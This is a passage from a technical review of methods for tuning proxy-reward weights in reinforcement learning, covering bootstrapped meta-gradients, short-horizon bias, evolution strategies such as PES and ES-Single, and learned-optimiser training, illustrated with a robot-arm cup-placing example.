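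Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the idea to neural-network policies and continuous actions. A network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, so their gradient is approximate, and the resulting error remains however long the tuner runs. Apart from this error, reducing the average squared outer gradient to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many samples, compared with eight times as many for the best earlier method that could handle continuous actions and about eleven for the sampling version of Yang and colleagues' method.

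Saxena and colleagues drop the requirement for a single best policy but keep the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the inner loop. Their proof also assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the policy the algorithm selects, though the algorithm never computes the Hessian. It further assumes a lower bound on the log-probability of every action, which rules out the loss of exploration that makes early mistakes so hard to repair.

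In their experiments, a simulated walker and cheetah learned from 500 preference labels. The policy was updated 20,000 times between rounds of new labels, once per time step, so it had far more time to settle than in BARFI. Over five seeds, the method earned more reward than an earlier method that also avoids the Hessian. But the outer loop scored the learned reward by how well it predicted preferences, so the experiments don't show how the method would set a proxy's weight when successes are rare.

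### A policy that settles without finding the goal

An inner loop can also converge before the arm has succeeded once. Suppose the proxy rewards having the hand near the cup, and the arm settles into hovering there. Every true return is 0, so the estimate of ∇J is 0, and multiplying it by any inverse Hessian still gives 0. The theorems guarantee only a small outer gradient, and this arm appears to meet that condition from the start. Longer training makes success less likely if the arm explores less as it settles.

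MountainCar has the sparsest reward of BARFI's tests, but it doesn't cover this case. Adding the speed proxy to the true reward already got the car to the top in about 63% of episodes, so the tuner had plenty of successes to learn from.

A lifetime value function can do better here if it has learned from other lifetimes. In Key-Box, a new agent with the learned reward went for the key because earlier agents had opened boxes, while an agent with only the true reward never discovered this for itself. For the robot arm, the earlier successes would have to come from a simulator or an easier version of the task, such as one where each episode starts with the cup already in the gripper.

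## Do bootstrapped targets make the tuner look further ahead?

A tuner can use the policy from a few updates later in the same run as its target, so it needs neither earlier lifetimes nor a converged policy. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, by Sebastian Flennerhag and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), adjusts the settings so that the policy reaches that target sooner. In a small grid world and in Atari games, this lengthened the useful horizon by a handful of updates. But the tuners in those experiments adjusted entropy weights and other loss settings, not the weight on a proxy reward. In the tossing example, the method can push that weight the wrong way even when it looks far enough ahead.

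### Training towards a later policy

The method adds a *bootstrap length* L to the unroll length K. Applied to reward weights, one outer step works like this:

1. Make K policy updates with the current weights w. The result is θ_K, and the tuner keeps track of dθ_K/dw.
2. Make L − 1 further updates with the same w, without tracking any derivative.
3. Take one last gradient step on the true reward alone. The result is the *bootstrapped target*, θ̃ = θ_{K+L−1} + α∇J(θ_{K+L−1}).
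4. Freeze θ̃, so that it counts as a constant from here on.
5. Move w so that K updates would have brought the policy closer to θ̃:

w ← w − β·dμ(θ̃, θ_K(w))/dw.

The *matching function* μ measures how different two policies are. The simplest choice is half the squared distance between their parameters, which moves w by

β·(θ̃ − θ_K)·dθ_K/dw.

The ordinary meta-gradient changes w by β·∇J(θ_K)·dθ_K/dw. The bootstrapped version replaces ∇J(θ_K), the direction in which the true return rises fastest at θ_K, with the vector from θ_K to the target. With L = 1, the target is θ_K + α∇J(θ_K), so the two formulas agree up to the constant α. The ordinary meta-gradient is therefore the special case of the bootstrapped one with L = 1 and squared distance.

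Lengthening L takes little extra computation or memory. The tuner stores intermediate results for only K updates, and the other L − 1 take no more computation than ordinary training. They can even add no computation, because the agent would have made them anyway and the tuner can use them afterwards.

But the second factor is still dθ_K/dw, so the formula leaves out how a different w would have changed the L − 1 later updates. An ordinary unroll of K + L updates includes that effect, so its estimate can differ from the one a bootstrapped target gives, even in sign.

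### Comparing behaviour instead of parameters

Distance between parameters is a crude measure of difference. A large change in one parameter of a network may leave the robot arm's behaviour as it was, while a small change in another makes it drop the cup. The DeepMind researchers therefore mostly used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares action probabilities:

KL(π̃ ‖ π_K) = Σ_a π̃(a)·log(π̃(a)/π_K(a)),

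averaged over the states the agent visits. Here π̃ is the target's policy and π_K is the policy after K updates.

For a softmax policy, lowering this divergence pushes the score of action a in proportion to π̃(a) − π_K(a). If the arm places the cup carefully 1% of the time after K updates and 20% of the time under the target, the push is 0.19. The ordinary policy gradient scales its push by the action's current probability, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the push could not exceed 0.01. KL matching can therefore give a strong signal where the true return is nearly flat. But the arm first has to discover careful placing during the later updates, and dθ_K/dw may still be tiny for an action it rarely takes.

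### What does the theorem guarantee?

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* includes a theorem about what one outer step achieves. Let D = dθ_K/dw and G = DDᵀ. Multiplying a direction by G shows how the policy would move if w took a gradient step aimed in that direction. For small step sizes and exact gradients, J(θ_K) rises by approximately

(β/α)·[μ(θ̃, θ_K) − μ(θ̃, θ_K + αG∇J(θ_K))].

The first term is the distance to the target. The second is the distance that would remain if the policy moved in the direction that increases the true return, to the extent that w can move it that way. The outer step therefore helps if this move also brings the policy closer to the target. A distant target gives a stronger signal but is less likely to lie in a direction from θ_K that increases the true return.

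The theorem shows that infinitely many targets satisfy this condition, and a corollary shows that a suitably scaled one improves J(θ_K) at least as much as the ordinary meta-gradient does. Neither result shows that L − 1 further updates and a final step produce such a target. The researchers chose that method because it worked well in experiments.

The guarantee covers J(θ_K), the return after K updates, not the return at the end of the run. In the tossing example with K = 5, the arm does better after five updates if w is lower. Any target that satisfies the guarantee there must lower w, which is the wrong direction for a run of 100 updates, so a target that corrects the bias cannot satisfy the guarantee.

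### A room where the rewards flip

The main test of the horizon used the room with one good and one bad object that Vuorio and colleagues later adapted. In the original version, the two rewards swapped every 100,000 steps, and each step that reached neither object gave a reward of −0.04. The agent had no memory, so it had to explore and relearn after each swap. It updated its policy every 16 steps, or 6,250 times between swaps.

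As in that later study, a small network used recent average rewards to set the weight on the entropy bonus. The bootstrapped version left the entropy bonus out of the final step towards the target. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds, and both ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients beat the best fixed weight.

The bootstrapped tuner benefited from looking further ahead, whereas ordinary meta-gradients showed no clear gain from a larger K. With K = 1 and L = 7, the bootstrapped tuner beat the ordinary tuner with K = 8, although it differentiated through only one update. Ordinary meta-gradients also let the policy's entropy shrink unless the outer objective rewarded entropy. The bootstrapped tuner learned to vary exploration without an entropy bonus in the final step, and adding one made no significant difference to the total return.

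Bootstrapping alone did not remove the short-horizon bias. With K = 1 and L = 1, the learned entropy weights collapsed into a narrow range, another sign of a short horizon. Very long horizons also did worse, because they kept the tuner from adapting quickly after a swap. For a given total horizon, a larger K was always better, so the updates that the tuner does not differentiate through, though they take less compute, are less effective than those it does.

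The researchers also tuned ε, the probability that an agent picks a random action. The agent used Q-learning, so it learned the value of each action and took the best one when not acting randomly. Ordinary meta-gradients can't tune ε because they differentiate through the update rule, and ε does not appear in it. The bootstrapped version compares the agent's current choices with those it would make after L more updates. It raises ε if the preferred action changes and lowers ε if not. This beat the best fixed ε, and a larger L again helped.

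### How much of the Atari gain came from the horizon?

The larger test used 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play per game and three seeds. The baseline was STACX, a 2020 agent that uses one-step meta-gradients to tune its discount, its loss weights and several other settings. Changing only the outer objective gave the following median scores, on a scale where 100% is human performance.

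| Outer objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient (STACX) | about 350% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching policies | about 500% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching policies and critics | about 520% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 4, matching policies and critics | about 610% |

More than half of the gain appeared at L = 1, where the target uses the same data and gradient as the baseline. The researchers attributed about 45% of the gain to using a better optimiser for the target's final step, 25% to the matching function and 30% to the larger L. Most of the gain came from a better outer objective rather than a longer horizon.

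The horizon also stayed short compared with the run. The reported batch settings imply roughly 400,000 updates per game, and with K = 1 and L = 4 the target lies five updates from the start of the window. Four updates of lookahead worked better than one, but this result can't show whether the tuner would favour a setting whose benefits appear after thousands of updates.

Results varied by game. The score on Asteroids rose from about 238,000 at L = 1 to 290,000 at L = 4, while the score on Bank Heist fell from 1,325 to 0, where the baseline scored 1,329. L may not explain either difference, because each game had three seeds and gradient clipping also changed between the two versions. In the games the researchers examined, raising K to 2 generally made the agent worse. The additional updates in K changed the agent itself and used old, stored experience, whereas the additional updates in L only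 shaped the target. The tuner could therefore learn from a rough forecast without the agent having to follow it.

The savings in computation were clearer. With K = 1 and L = 1, the bootstrapped agent ran 20% slower than the baseline because it had to compute the target. But at a horizon of four, it ran about twice as fast with a large L as the baseline did with a large K. With K = 8, the full-size network no longer fit into memory.

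### The tossing example with K = 5

The arm that divides its practice between tossing the cup and placing it carefully can illustrate what a bootstrapped target does to a reward weight. Each update adds 1 − w units of practice to tossing and w to careful placing, which works better in the long run. In this example, the matching function is half the squared distance between amounts of practice. The final step is one unit of practice, the same size as any other update, and is split between the two routes in proportion to how fast each currently raises J.

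Starting from an untrained arm, the tuner pushes w by

K·[(L − 1)(2w − 1) + F],

where F is the share of the final step that goes to careful placing minus the share that goes to tossing.

At w = 0.5 the first term is 0, so only the final step matters. After K + L − 1 updates, the arm has practised careful placing for half of that time, and F is positive once K + L − 1 exceeds 25. With K = 5, L must be at least 22. An ordinary unroll needs more than 25 updates to get the same sign, but the bootstrapped tuner gets it while differentiating through only five.

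This no longer works if the weight is slightly lower. At w = 0.49 and L = 31, the final step still favours careful placing, with F = 0.16. But the first term is 30 × (−0.02) = −0.6, so the tuner lowers w, whereas an ordinary unroll of 35 updates would raise it.

The first term comes from the L − 1 updates that the arm makes with the existing weight. At w = 0.49, tossing leads careful placing by 0.1 units of practice after five updates and by 0.7 after 35. To get closer to the 35-update target within five updates, the arm has to toss more, so this term pushes the weight in the direction that strengthens the arm's small existing preference for tossing.

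The next table compares the weights at which the two kinds of tuner start to raise w.

| Updates before the true gradient counts | Ordinary, differentiating through all | Bootstrapped, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | Never |
| 11 | Never | Above 0.53 |
| 35 | Above 0.36 | Above 0.497 |
| 100 | Above 0.125 | Above 0.497 |

A longer horizon lets the ordinary tuner recover from lower starting weights, but the lowest starting weight from which the bootstrapped tuner can recover stays just below one half. Increasing L gives the final step better information, but it also adds self-generated updates, and the final step is still only one update.

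Above the threshold, the same term drives w towards 1, which helps only by luck. If the proxy rewards tossing instead and the true reward leads to careful practice, w = 1 is the worst weight. At w = 0.51 and L = 31, the bootstrapped tuner still raises w, although the final step favours careful placing.

A different matching function would change the result. If the tuner compared shares of practice instead of amounts, the self-generated updates would cancel out and only the final step would change w, because a constant w gives the same share after 35 updates as after five. For real policies, no ready-made measure separates the effect of the self-generated updates from that of the final step this cleanly, and KL matching is not guaranteed to do so.

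### A target that feeds on itself

A similar failure occurred in the grid-world experiments when the researchers used the learned entropy weight for every step towards the target, including the last. The weight rose to its maximum and the agent's return collapsed. A high weight produced a more random target, and matching that target required an even higher weight. Leaving the entropy bonus out of the final step broke this loop. The final step also needed fresh experience in Ms Pacman, where using only stored experience made learning worse.

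One grounded step may not be enough. In the reaching-speed example, the best speed is 10, each update moves the speed halfway to 10 + w, and the best constant weight for a three-update run is 1.43. Suppose a bootstrapped tuner with K = 1 always starts from speed 0 and adjusts w until θ_1 equals the target.

| Bootstrap length L | Weight at which the tuner stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 |
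| 4 | 150 |

With L = 3 and w = 70, the speed goes from 0 to 40, 60 and 70, and the final step on the true reward brings it back to 40. That equals θ_1, so the tuner finds nothing to correct, although the arm ends the run seven times too fast. Each additional self-generated update moves the target further out, and the single true step only undoes half of the excess. (An online tuner that starts the next window at speed 40 would get a different signal and might bring w down.)

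### What grounds the target when the true reward is silent?

When the arm succeeds only once in 1,000 episodes, most batches contain no success. With plain returns, the final step is then 0 and the target is θ_{K+L−1}. If L = 1, the target equals θ_K and w does not change, as with an ordinary meta-gradient. If L is larger, w keeps changing without any true reward.

If the true reward gives no signal throughout the window, only the proxy moves the policy, by αw·g_proxy per update. As long as g_proxy stays about the same, the bootstrapped target lies further in that direction, and a larger w moves the policy there sooner. The tuner therefore raises any positive weight, whatever behavior the proxy rewards, and each increase is proportional to the current weight. For example, an arm that is learning to hover near the cup gets a stronger reward for hovering. Unlike drift from noise, these changes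 all increase the weight, so they don't cancel.

The loop can also get stuck at a bad policy. Once hovering is fully learned, further updates no longer change the policy, so the target coincides with θ_K and the outer gradient disappears. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) considers the same problem in supervised learning, where a bootstrapped target helped to tune the starting parameters of networks that represent images and other signals. A starting point would match its target perfectly if the L additional updates changed nothing. In those experiments the target stayed ahead of the K-step network, so the tuner always had a gap to reduce. But a supervised loss gives a useful gradient on every batch, while a rare true reward does not.

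Using a critic in the final step does not guarantee that the tuner looks further ahead. Bonnet and colleagues gave two tuners a critic with the wrong discount, and both failed, including one that used a bootstrapped target. They also point out that the bootstrapped Atari agent stayed below human performance on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing, which all have delayed rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring, both the bootstrapped agents and the baseline scored 0.

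The final step could instead use a lifetime value function like that of Zheng and colleagues, if earlier lifetimes are available to train it. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) describes a related option, which creates the target by shifting the policy towards actions whose estimated value has risen, without training the policy further. Both options depend on value estimates, and there is nothing to train these on before the first success.

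A designer with a single run can at least stop the drift by skipping the outer step whenever the final batch contains no success. For the arm, that would leave few outer steps, so it would be more useful to collect a larger batch, such as 3,200 episodes, for the final update only. The other K + L − 1 updates could keep their usual batches of 32.

### Targets as predictions of the next gradient

*Optimistic Meta-Gradients* (Flennerhag, Zahavy and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that the method converges. The proof treats a bootstrapped target as a *hint* about the next gradient. Optimisers that use such predictions are called optimistic and can be much faster if the predictions are good. In the setting of the proof, the gap to the best possible loss after T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T with ordinary meta-gradients and 1/T² with accurate hints.

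The proof assumes a noiseless, convex loss, which has no separate valleys, and an update that is linear in the tuned settings plus a constant. A policy update with reward weight w meets the second condition exactly, because w multiplies g_proxy. The first condition fails in the cases where short-horizon bias does the most damage. A convex loss has no shortcut that competes with a better route, so the proof can't show that the tuner would choose the better one.

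Flennerhag and colleagues also warn that bootstrapped targets can make training diverge through feedback if the final gradient is badly scaled. Their analysis suggests subtracting the previous hint before adding a new one. Hints then stop accumulating, so w depends on the latest hint plus the sum of all past one-update meta-gradients.

In the tossing example, this correction would stop the self-generated updates from pushing w further at every outer step. Only the one-update meta-gradient would still accumulate, and it is negative until the arm has practised careful placing for 12.5 units. The correction would therefore make the tuner more stable but, over many outer steps, bring back the original short-horizon bias.

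The optimistic tuner learned faster than the ordinary one in experiments on convex problems and on a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet with a separate learning rate for every parameter. Neither experiment included an agent whose actions change its data.

### A target needs a tuner that can respond

*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) reuses the room with the flipping rewards to test how much the tuner's inputs matter. In the original experiment, the entropy weight was a function of recent rewards. The paper compares this with a single adjustable number and with a function of richer statistics, such as the critic's errors. The table gives the total return on the paper's scale after 10 million steps, averaged over ten seeds. Standard deviations ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

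| Tuner | Single number | Function of recent rewards | Function of richer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 1.24 | – | – |
| Ordinary meta-gradient | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrapped | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.79 |

Replacing the ordinary objective with the bootstrapped one raised the return by 0.03 for a single number, well within the noise, and by about 0.16 for the functions. Adding recent rewards as an input made a bigger difference with either objective. With a single number, the entropy weight stayed almost constant through the swaps because the tuner could not change it quickly enough. With recent rewards as input, it jumped after each swap and fell again as the agent relearned.

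Luketina and colleagues then varied the time between reward swaps. When the rewards swapped every 25,000 steps, or about 1,560 updates, every version of the tuner did worse than a fixed weight. They also tested a Q-learning agent in randomly generated grid worlds, with a new world every 100,000 steps. When the worlds rarely repeated, the bootstrapped tuner with a single number scored 11.7, while a fixed setting scored 12.0. The tuner scored 13.4 when it took recent rewards as input.

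These results favour making a reward weight depend on the agent's recent progress, so that a proxy can count for a lot early on and fade later. But in the room, the agent learned from a fresh start 100 times within one run, so the tuner could be trained over many cycles to increase exploration when rewards fell. The robot arm learns to place the cup only once, so there are no earlier cycles for tuning how the weight should depend on its success rate.

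### Has anyone used bootstrapped targets on reward weights?

No published experiment appears to have tuned the weight of a proxy reward with a bootstrapped target. Later work on learned rewards has used other outer objectives, such as the one-step meta-gradient from which Devidze derives his update. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) lists earlier methods that learned rewards by differentiating through policy updates, none of which used a bootstrapped target. Its own method learns a reward without differentiating through those updates.

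The clearest recent change is to take the target from a source other than the learner's own future. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trains a learned optimiser, a neural network that computes the updates for other networks. Early in training, this optimiser performs too poorly for its own runs to give useful outer gradients, so it first imitates a reliable hand-designed optimiser. The weight on imitation then falls as the weight on the task rises. With the same computation, this allowed longer unrolls and gave lower losses at horizons of 2,000 and 10,000 updates.

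A reward tuner could borrow the idea by taking as its early target a policy that already places the cup, perhaps one trained in a simulator or from demonstrations. This target would point towards success even in batches where the arm never succeeds, and changing w could not alter it. But the designer would first need such a policy, and training the arm to imitate it directly may then work better than tuning a proxy.

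## Do evolution strategies avoid the problem?

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid only part of the problem. They estimate the effect of the reward weights w by training with slightly different weights and comparing the results. This removes one source of bias, because there is no derivative to truncate. But the designer must still choose how long each run lasts, and with short runs ES has the same short-horizon bias as a short unroll.

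### Comparing pairs of runs

Let F(w) be the true return at the end of a run with reward weights w. The tuner draws a random perturbation ε, with one number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It trains two copies of the policy from the same starting point, one with w + ε and one with w − ε, and computes

ε·[F(w + ε) − F(w − ε)]/(2σ²).

If the perturbation is small, the bracket is close to twice the dot product of ε and ∇F. Multiplying by ε and averaging over many draws then gives ∇F, because the entries of ε are uncorrelated and their cross terms cancel. Pairing opposite perturbations also subtracts the return that the two runs share, which would otherwise add a lot of noise.

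The formula contains only two final scores, so the tuner never differentiates the policy update. It needs no Hessians and stores no intermediate policies, and the inner loop can use any learning method. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2024 paper on learning objective functions for agents, uses ES partly because memory use doesn't grow with the number of inner updates.

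Like the finite differences in the section on longer unrolls, ES also accounts for the path through the data, because each copy of the policy plays its own episodes. It therefore needs no equivalent of the sampling correction, as Vuorio and colleagues point out.

Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average of F over weights scattered around w. The smoothing helps when long runs produce cliffs. In the earlier example, the exact slope at w = 0.45 was about 10⁻²⁷. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed slope there is about 3.5, because many of the perturbed runs land on the other side of the cliff.

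Smoothing does not help with every obstacle. In the tossing example, a tuner with the full horizon still lowers w from any starting point below 0.125. The return there is a quadratic function of w, and smoothing a quadratic raises it by a constant without changing its slope, so ES would lower w too.

### Short runs give the wrong sign

The long-run check in the section on longer unrolls amounts to one pair of ES runs for the tossing example, with w = 0.5 and a perturbation of 0.1. After 100 updates, the run with the higher weight succeeded more often (46% against 31%), so the estimated slope is +0.75. After five updates, the run with the lower weight succeeded more often (0.79% against 0.59%), so the estimated slope is −0.01. ES with five-update runs therefore lowers w, as a five-update meta-gradient would.

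Separating two success rates p and q by two standard errors takes

4·[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

test episodes per policy, or about 80 for the long runs and 13,700 for the short ones. If each update uses ten episodes, the two long runs take 2,000 training episodes and about 160 test episodes. The two short runs take only 100 training episodes but 27,400 test episodes. The comparison with the wrong answer therefore costs more than ten times as much.

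Real training is random, so establishing the sign with long runs takes more compute than this. If repeated runs with the same weight end with success rates that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the designer would need about four pairs of long runs. If the true reward is so rare that both runs in a pair end with a return of 0, the estimate is 0 at any horizon.

### The cost of many weights

With a single weight and σ = 0.1, a draw of ε = 0.1 in the 100-update example gives an estimate of 0.75, a draw of 0.2 gives 3.0, and a draw of 0.05 gives about 0.19. The estimates average 0.75 over many draws, but the random size of the perturbation adds noise even when the scores are exact.

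This noise grows with the number of weights. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) shows that for P weights, the total variance of the estimate from one pair is (P + 1) times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the standard deviation to half the gradient's length therefore takes 4(P + 1) pairs. The table applies this to the robot arm, where each complete run takes 50,000 episodes.

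| Reward weights | Pairs | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 4,004 | 400 million |

A tuner can take noisier steps and let the errors average out, but the total compute still rises roughly in proportion to P. With one to three weights, the designer can also shift each weight up and down by a fixed amount instead of drawing random shifts, which takes one pair of evaluations per weight if the scores are precise.

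Evolution strategies work well for tuning the weights of a handful of proxies, but poorly when each state and action has its own weight, because each pair of runs produces only one number, the difference in return, for estimating the effects of all the weights. Backpropagation gives a derivative for every weight in a single pass.

### Splitting the run into segments

Another drawback of full-length ES is that it updates w only after the runs have finished. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to update w after short segments without changing the horizon.

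We divide a run of T updates into M segments of K updates and let F_j be the score collected in segment j. We treat each segment as having its own copy of the weights, w_1 to w_M. Because every copy equals w, the full gradient is the sum of the gradients with respect to each copy.

Now give each copy its own perturbation, ε_1 to ε_M. By the usual ES argument, the gradient for copy i is the average of ε_i times the total score, divided by σ². Summing over the copies gives

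(1/σ²)·E[(ε_1 + … + ε_M)·(F_1 + … + F_M)].

Many of these products average to zero. The score in segment 3, for instance, can't depend on the perturbation in segment 8, because segment 8 hasn't happened yet. Dropping all such products leaves

(1/σ²)·E[Σ_j ξ_j·F_j], where ξ_j = ε_1 + … + ε_j.

In *persistent evolution strategies* (PES), each copy of the policy continues from where it left off, and the tuner multiplies each new segment's score by the sum of all the perturbations that copy has experienced. In practice, both PES and ordinary truncated ES use pairs of opposite perturbations. Truncated ES restarts both members of a pair from a shared policy at each segment and multiplies the score by only the current perturbation, ε_j, so it leaves out the effects of earlier weights.

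The PES sum omits no terms, so it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the full run's score, smoothed over separate random perturbations in each segment. If the score is a quadratic function of the weights, the estimate is also unbiased for the gradient of the unsmoothed score.

Summing the segment scores rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy. Vicol and colleagues target only the final policy by scoring each segment on how much it improved on the previous one, so the improvements add up to the final score.

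Each entry below is the average contribution to the slope in the tossing example, with 20 segments of five updates and w = 0.5.

| Segment | PES | Truncated ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 5 | +0.010 | 0 |
| 20 | +0.085 | +0.038 |
| Sum of all 20 | +0.75 | +0.275 |

PES recovers the full slope of 0.75. Truncated ES leaves out the benefit that early careful practice brings in later segments, so its total is too small. At w = 0.2, this omission reverses the sign, giving −0.04 when the true slope is +0.15.

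The first two PES contributions are also negative, and the running total doesn't return to 0 until the end of the fifth segment. A tuner that takes large steps after every segment could lower w a lot before the positive contributions arrive. The later segments would then start from policies that trained with several different weights, an effect called *hysteresis*. Taking small outer steps reduces hysteresis, as does running many pairs at different stages of training so that each outer step includes early and late segments.

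### What PES achieved

Vicol and colleagues first used a task designed to make short-horizon methods fail. It has a chain of 23 numbers, and only the first counts towards the score. At every step, each number moves halfway towards the next one (the last moves halfway towards 0), and then the first ten gain θ, the setting being tuned, while the other 13 lose θ. Raising θ lifts the first number at once, but the effect of the 13 subtractions eventually reaches it, and it settles at −6θ. Backpropagation through one or ten steps failed to find the right θ, while PES did about as well as an exact derivative. When the later ES-Single paper repeated the task, truncated ES matched one-step backpropagation exactly and moved θ the wrong way.

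They then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a digit classifier over 5,000 updates, with segments of 10 or 100. Truncated ES settled on a poor schedule, while PES found a good one. PES also worked when the score was classification accuracy, which has no useful derivative. In another test, PES tuned 29 settings at once, including the number of units in each layer, and beat both truncated ES and random search with less computation.

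One experiment involved reinforcement learning. It tuned the policy parameters of a simulated swimmer, so it tests the estimator but not the tuning of rewards. With segments of 100 time steps out of 1,000, PES matched full-length ES using slightly less experience, while truncated ES failed.

The weakness of PES is variance. On a small language-modelling task, the variance fell at first as the number of segments grew, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky found that PES works well with 10 to 100 segments but poorly with more. Splitting the robot arm's 5,000 updates into segments of five would make 1,000 segments, well above that range.

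### Keeping the same perturbation

In 2023, two groups independently proposed drawing one perturbation, ε, at the start of a run and keeping it until the end. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky called this ES-Single, and Li, Harrison and colleagues called it noise-reuse ES in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*. Because the tuner multiplies every segment's score by the same ε, it no longer has to keep a running sum, and the variance does not grow with the number of segments.

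Li and colleagues proved that, under a simplifying assumption about how the score responds to perturbations, no other schedule for redrawing the noise has lower variance. Fresh noise in each segment allows separate estimates of the effect of w in each one, but tuning requires only the total effect, so the extra information adds variance for no benefit.

In the chain task, PES needed 1,000 perturbed copies to do well, while ES-Single did well with four. The researchers also trained a learned optimiser over 5,000 updates in segments of ten. Truncated ES failed because of bias and PES did poorly because of variance, while ES-Single did much better than either.

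Li and colleagues also trained policies for two simulated robots, Swimmer and Half Cheetah. Truncated ES solved neither task. PES was slower than noise-reuse ES on Swimmer and did not solve Half Cheetah. Full-length ES took 10 times as long as noise-reuse ES on Swimmer and 60 times as long on Half Cheetah, assuming all the copies could run in parallel. Noise-reuse ES also used the least experience in total, so its advantage did not come only from parallel computing.

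Part of that advantage depends on the task. With the same computation, a designer can run one full-length pair or many pairs that each cover a different segment. The second option has lower variance if the segments mostly push w in the same direction. The tossing example easily meets this condition at w = 0.5, despite the two negative segments, but not near w = 0.125, where early losses cancel later gains. The advantage is therefore least certain where short-run and long-run effects conflict most.

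Neither method can measure late effects sooner. Both runs in a pair still have to complete all 5,000 updates before the tuner can measure what a weight does at update 5,000. With segments of 50 updates, the tuner can adjust w 100 times during those runs, but each pair still takes 100,000 episodes for the arm.

### Longer runs in 2026

An unbiased estimator helps only if the runs are long enough. In July 2026, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* addressed this problem for learned optimisers. Its method, ELO, uses PES with segments of 50 updates. Researchers usually start every run from scratch, which uses most of the computation on early training, even after the optimiser has learned to handle it well.

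ELO instead keeps a *resume buffer*. Each run lasts between 100 and 2,000 updates, drawn at random. When a run ends, ELO saves the state with the lowest loss, after which training had stalled or diverged. The next run starts from that state with probability 0.8 and from scratch otherwise. A chain of resumed runs can become very long. The latest update reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9.

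The buffer alone made outer training unstable because it exposed the optimiser to late training before the optimiser's updates were reliable. Imitating a hand-designed optimiser at first, as described in the previous section, solved this. Imitation alone brought a large improvement, and adding the buffer brought a further one, which grew later in training.

The researchers trained the optimisers on four tiny image tasks in less than seven hours on one H100 processor. They then used them to train much larger networks. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two image classifiers after 50,000 updates.

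| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (hand-designed) | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Same, trained with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 (learned) | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Same, trained with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 trained with ELO also beat AdamW and Muon, another strong hand-designed optimiser. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was better.

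The best resume probability depended on the length of the final task. On a small test of 10,000 updates, 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On the 124-million-parameter language model, which trained for about 19,000 updates, larger values did better.

The paper argues that gradients from resumed runs remain unbiased if the buffer also stores the accumulated perturbations. But the proof takes the resumption point as given, whereas ELO chooses that point by its loss, which depends on the perturbations. Resuming also gives late training more weight in the objective, which is the purpose of the buffer.

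A reward tuner could save policies at the point where the arm stops improving and test new weights from there. But if the true reward is sparse, the return may be 0 at every point so far, so the tuner can't use it to choose which policies to save.

### Evidence against ES

Vuorio and colleagues compared ES with meta-gradients in two of the experiments described earlier. In the bandit with a lifetime of 79 updates, ES had lower variance than meta-gradients computed with a full unroll and the full sampling correction. Running ES on random windows of the lifetime raised its variance, because the windows fell at different stages of the agent's life.

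In the room where two objects swap their rewards, ES learned quickly but then diverged from the solution it had reached, so it performed poorly overall. The researchers concluded that stable training with ES can be difficult.

This is the most relevant negative result, since the tuner adjusted an agent's entropy bonus during learning, but it is limited evidence against long-run ES. The runs were short windows of 8 to 64 updates, so the test didn't include PES or its successors. The tuned network had nearly 400 parameters, and at that size the noise in an estimate from a single pair of perturbations is about 20 times the length of the gradient. The researchers used a software library's default ES settings and three random seeds, and acknowledge that they could search only a limited range of settings.

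Other work is more favourable to ES. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites findings that evolution often discovers better learning algorithms than meta-gradients do, and uses ES for most of the neural networks it trains. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* made ES less sensitive to differences in reward scale between tasks by recording only which member of each pair of candidates did better. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual view that ES avoids much of the trouble with exploding gradients and memory use but has high variance and needs a lot of experience.

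### Training the reward by reinforcement learning

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, by Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), avoids differentiating through policy updates in another way. It treats the reward function as a second agent, a recurrent network that observes the learner's history. This agent's action at each step is the reward given to the learner. PPO trains the agent to maximise the learner's true return over a lifetime, treating the learner's updates as an unknown part of the environment.

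ES adds noise to the network's parameters, while this method adds noise to the rewards themselves. PPO can then compute ordinary gradients for the whole network, so the compute required does not rise with the number of parameters as it does with ES. But PPO still has to identify which of several thousand rewards improved the learner. The paper acknowledges that meta-gradients may give a less noisy signal, because they use information about how rewards change the policy.

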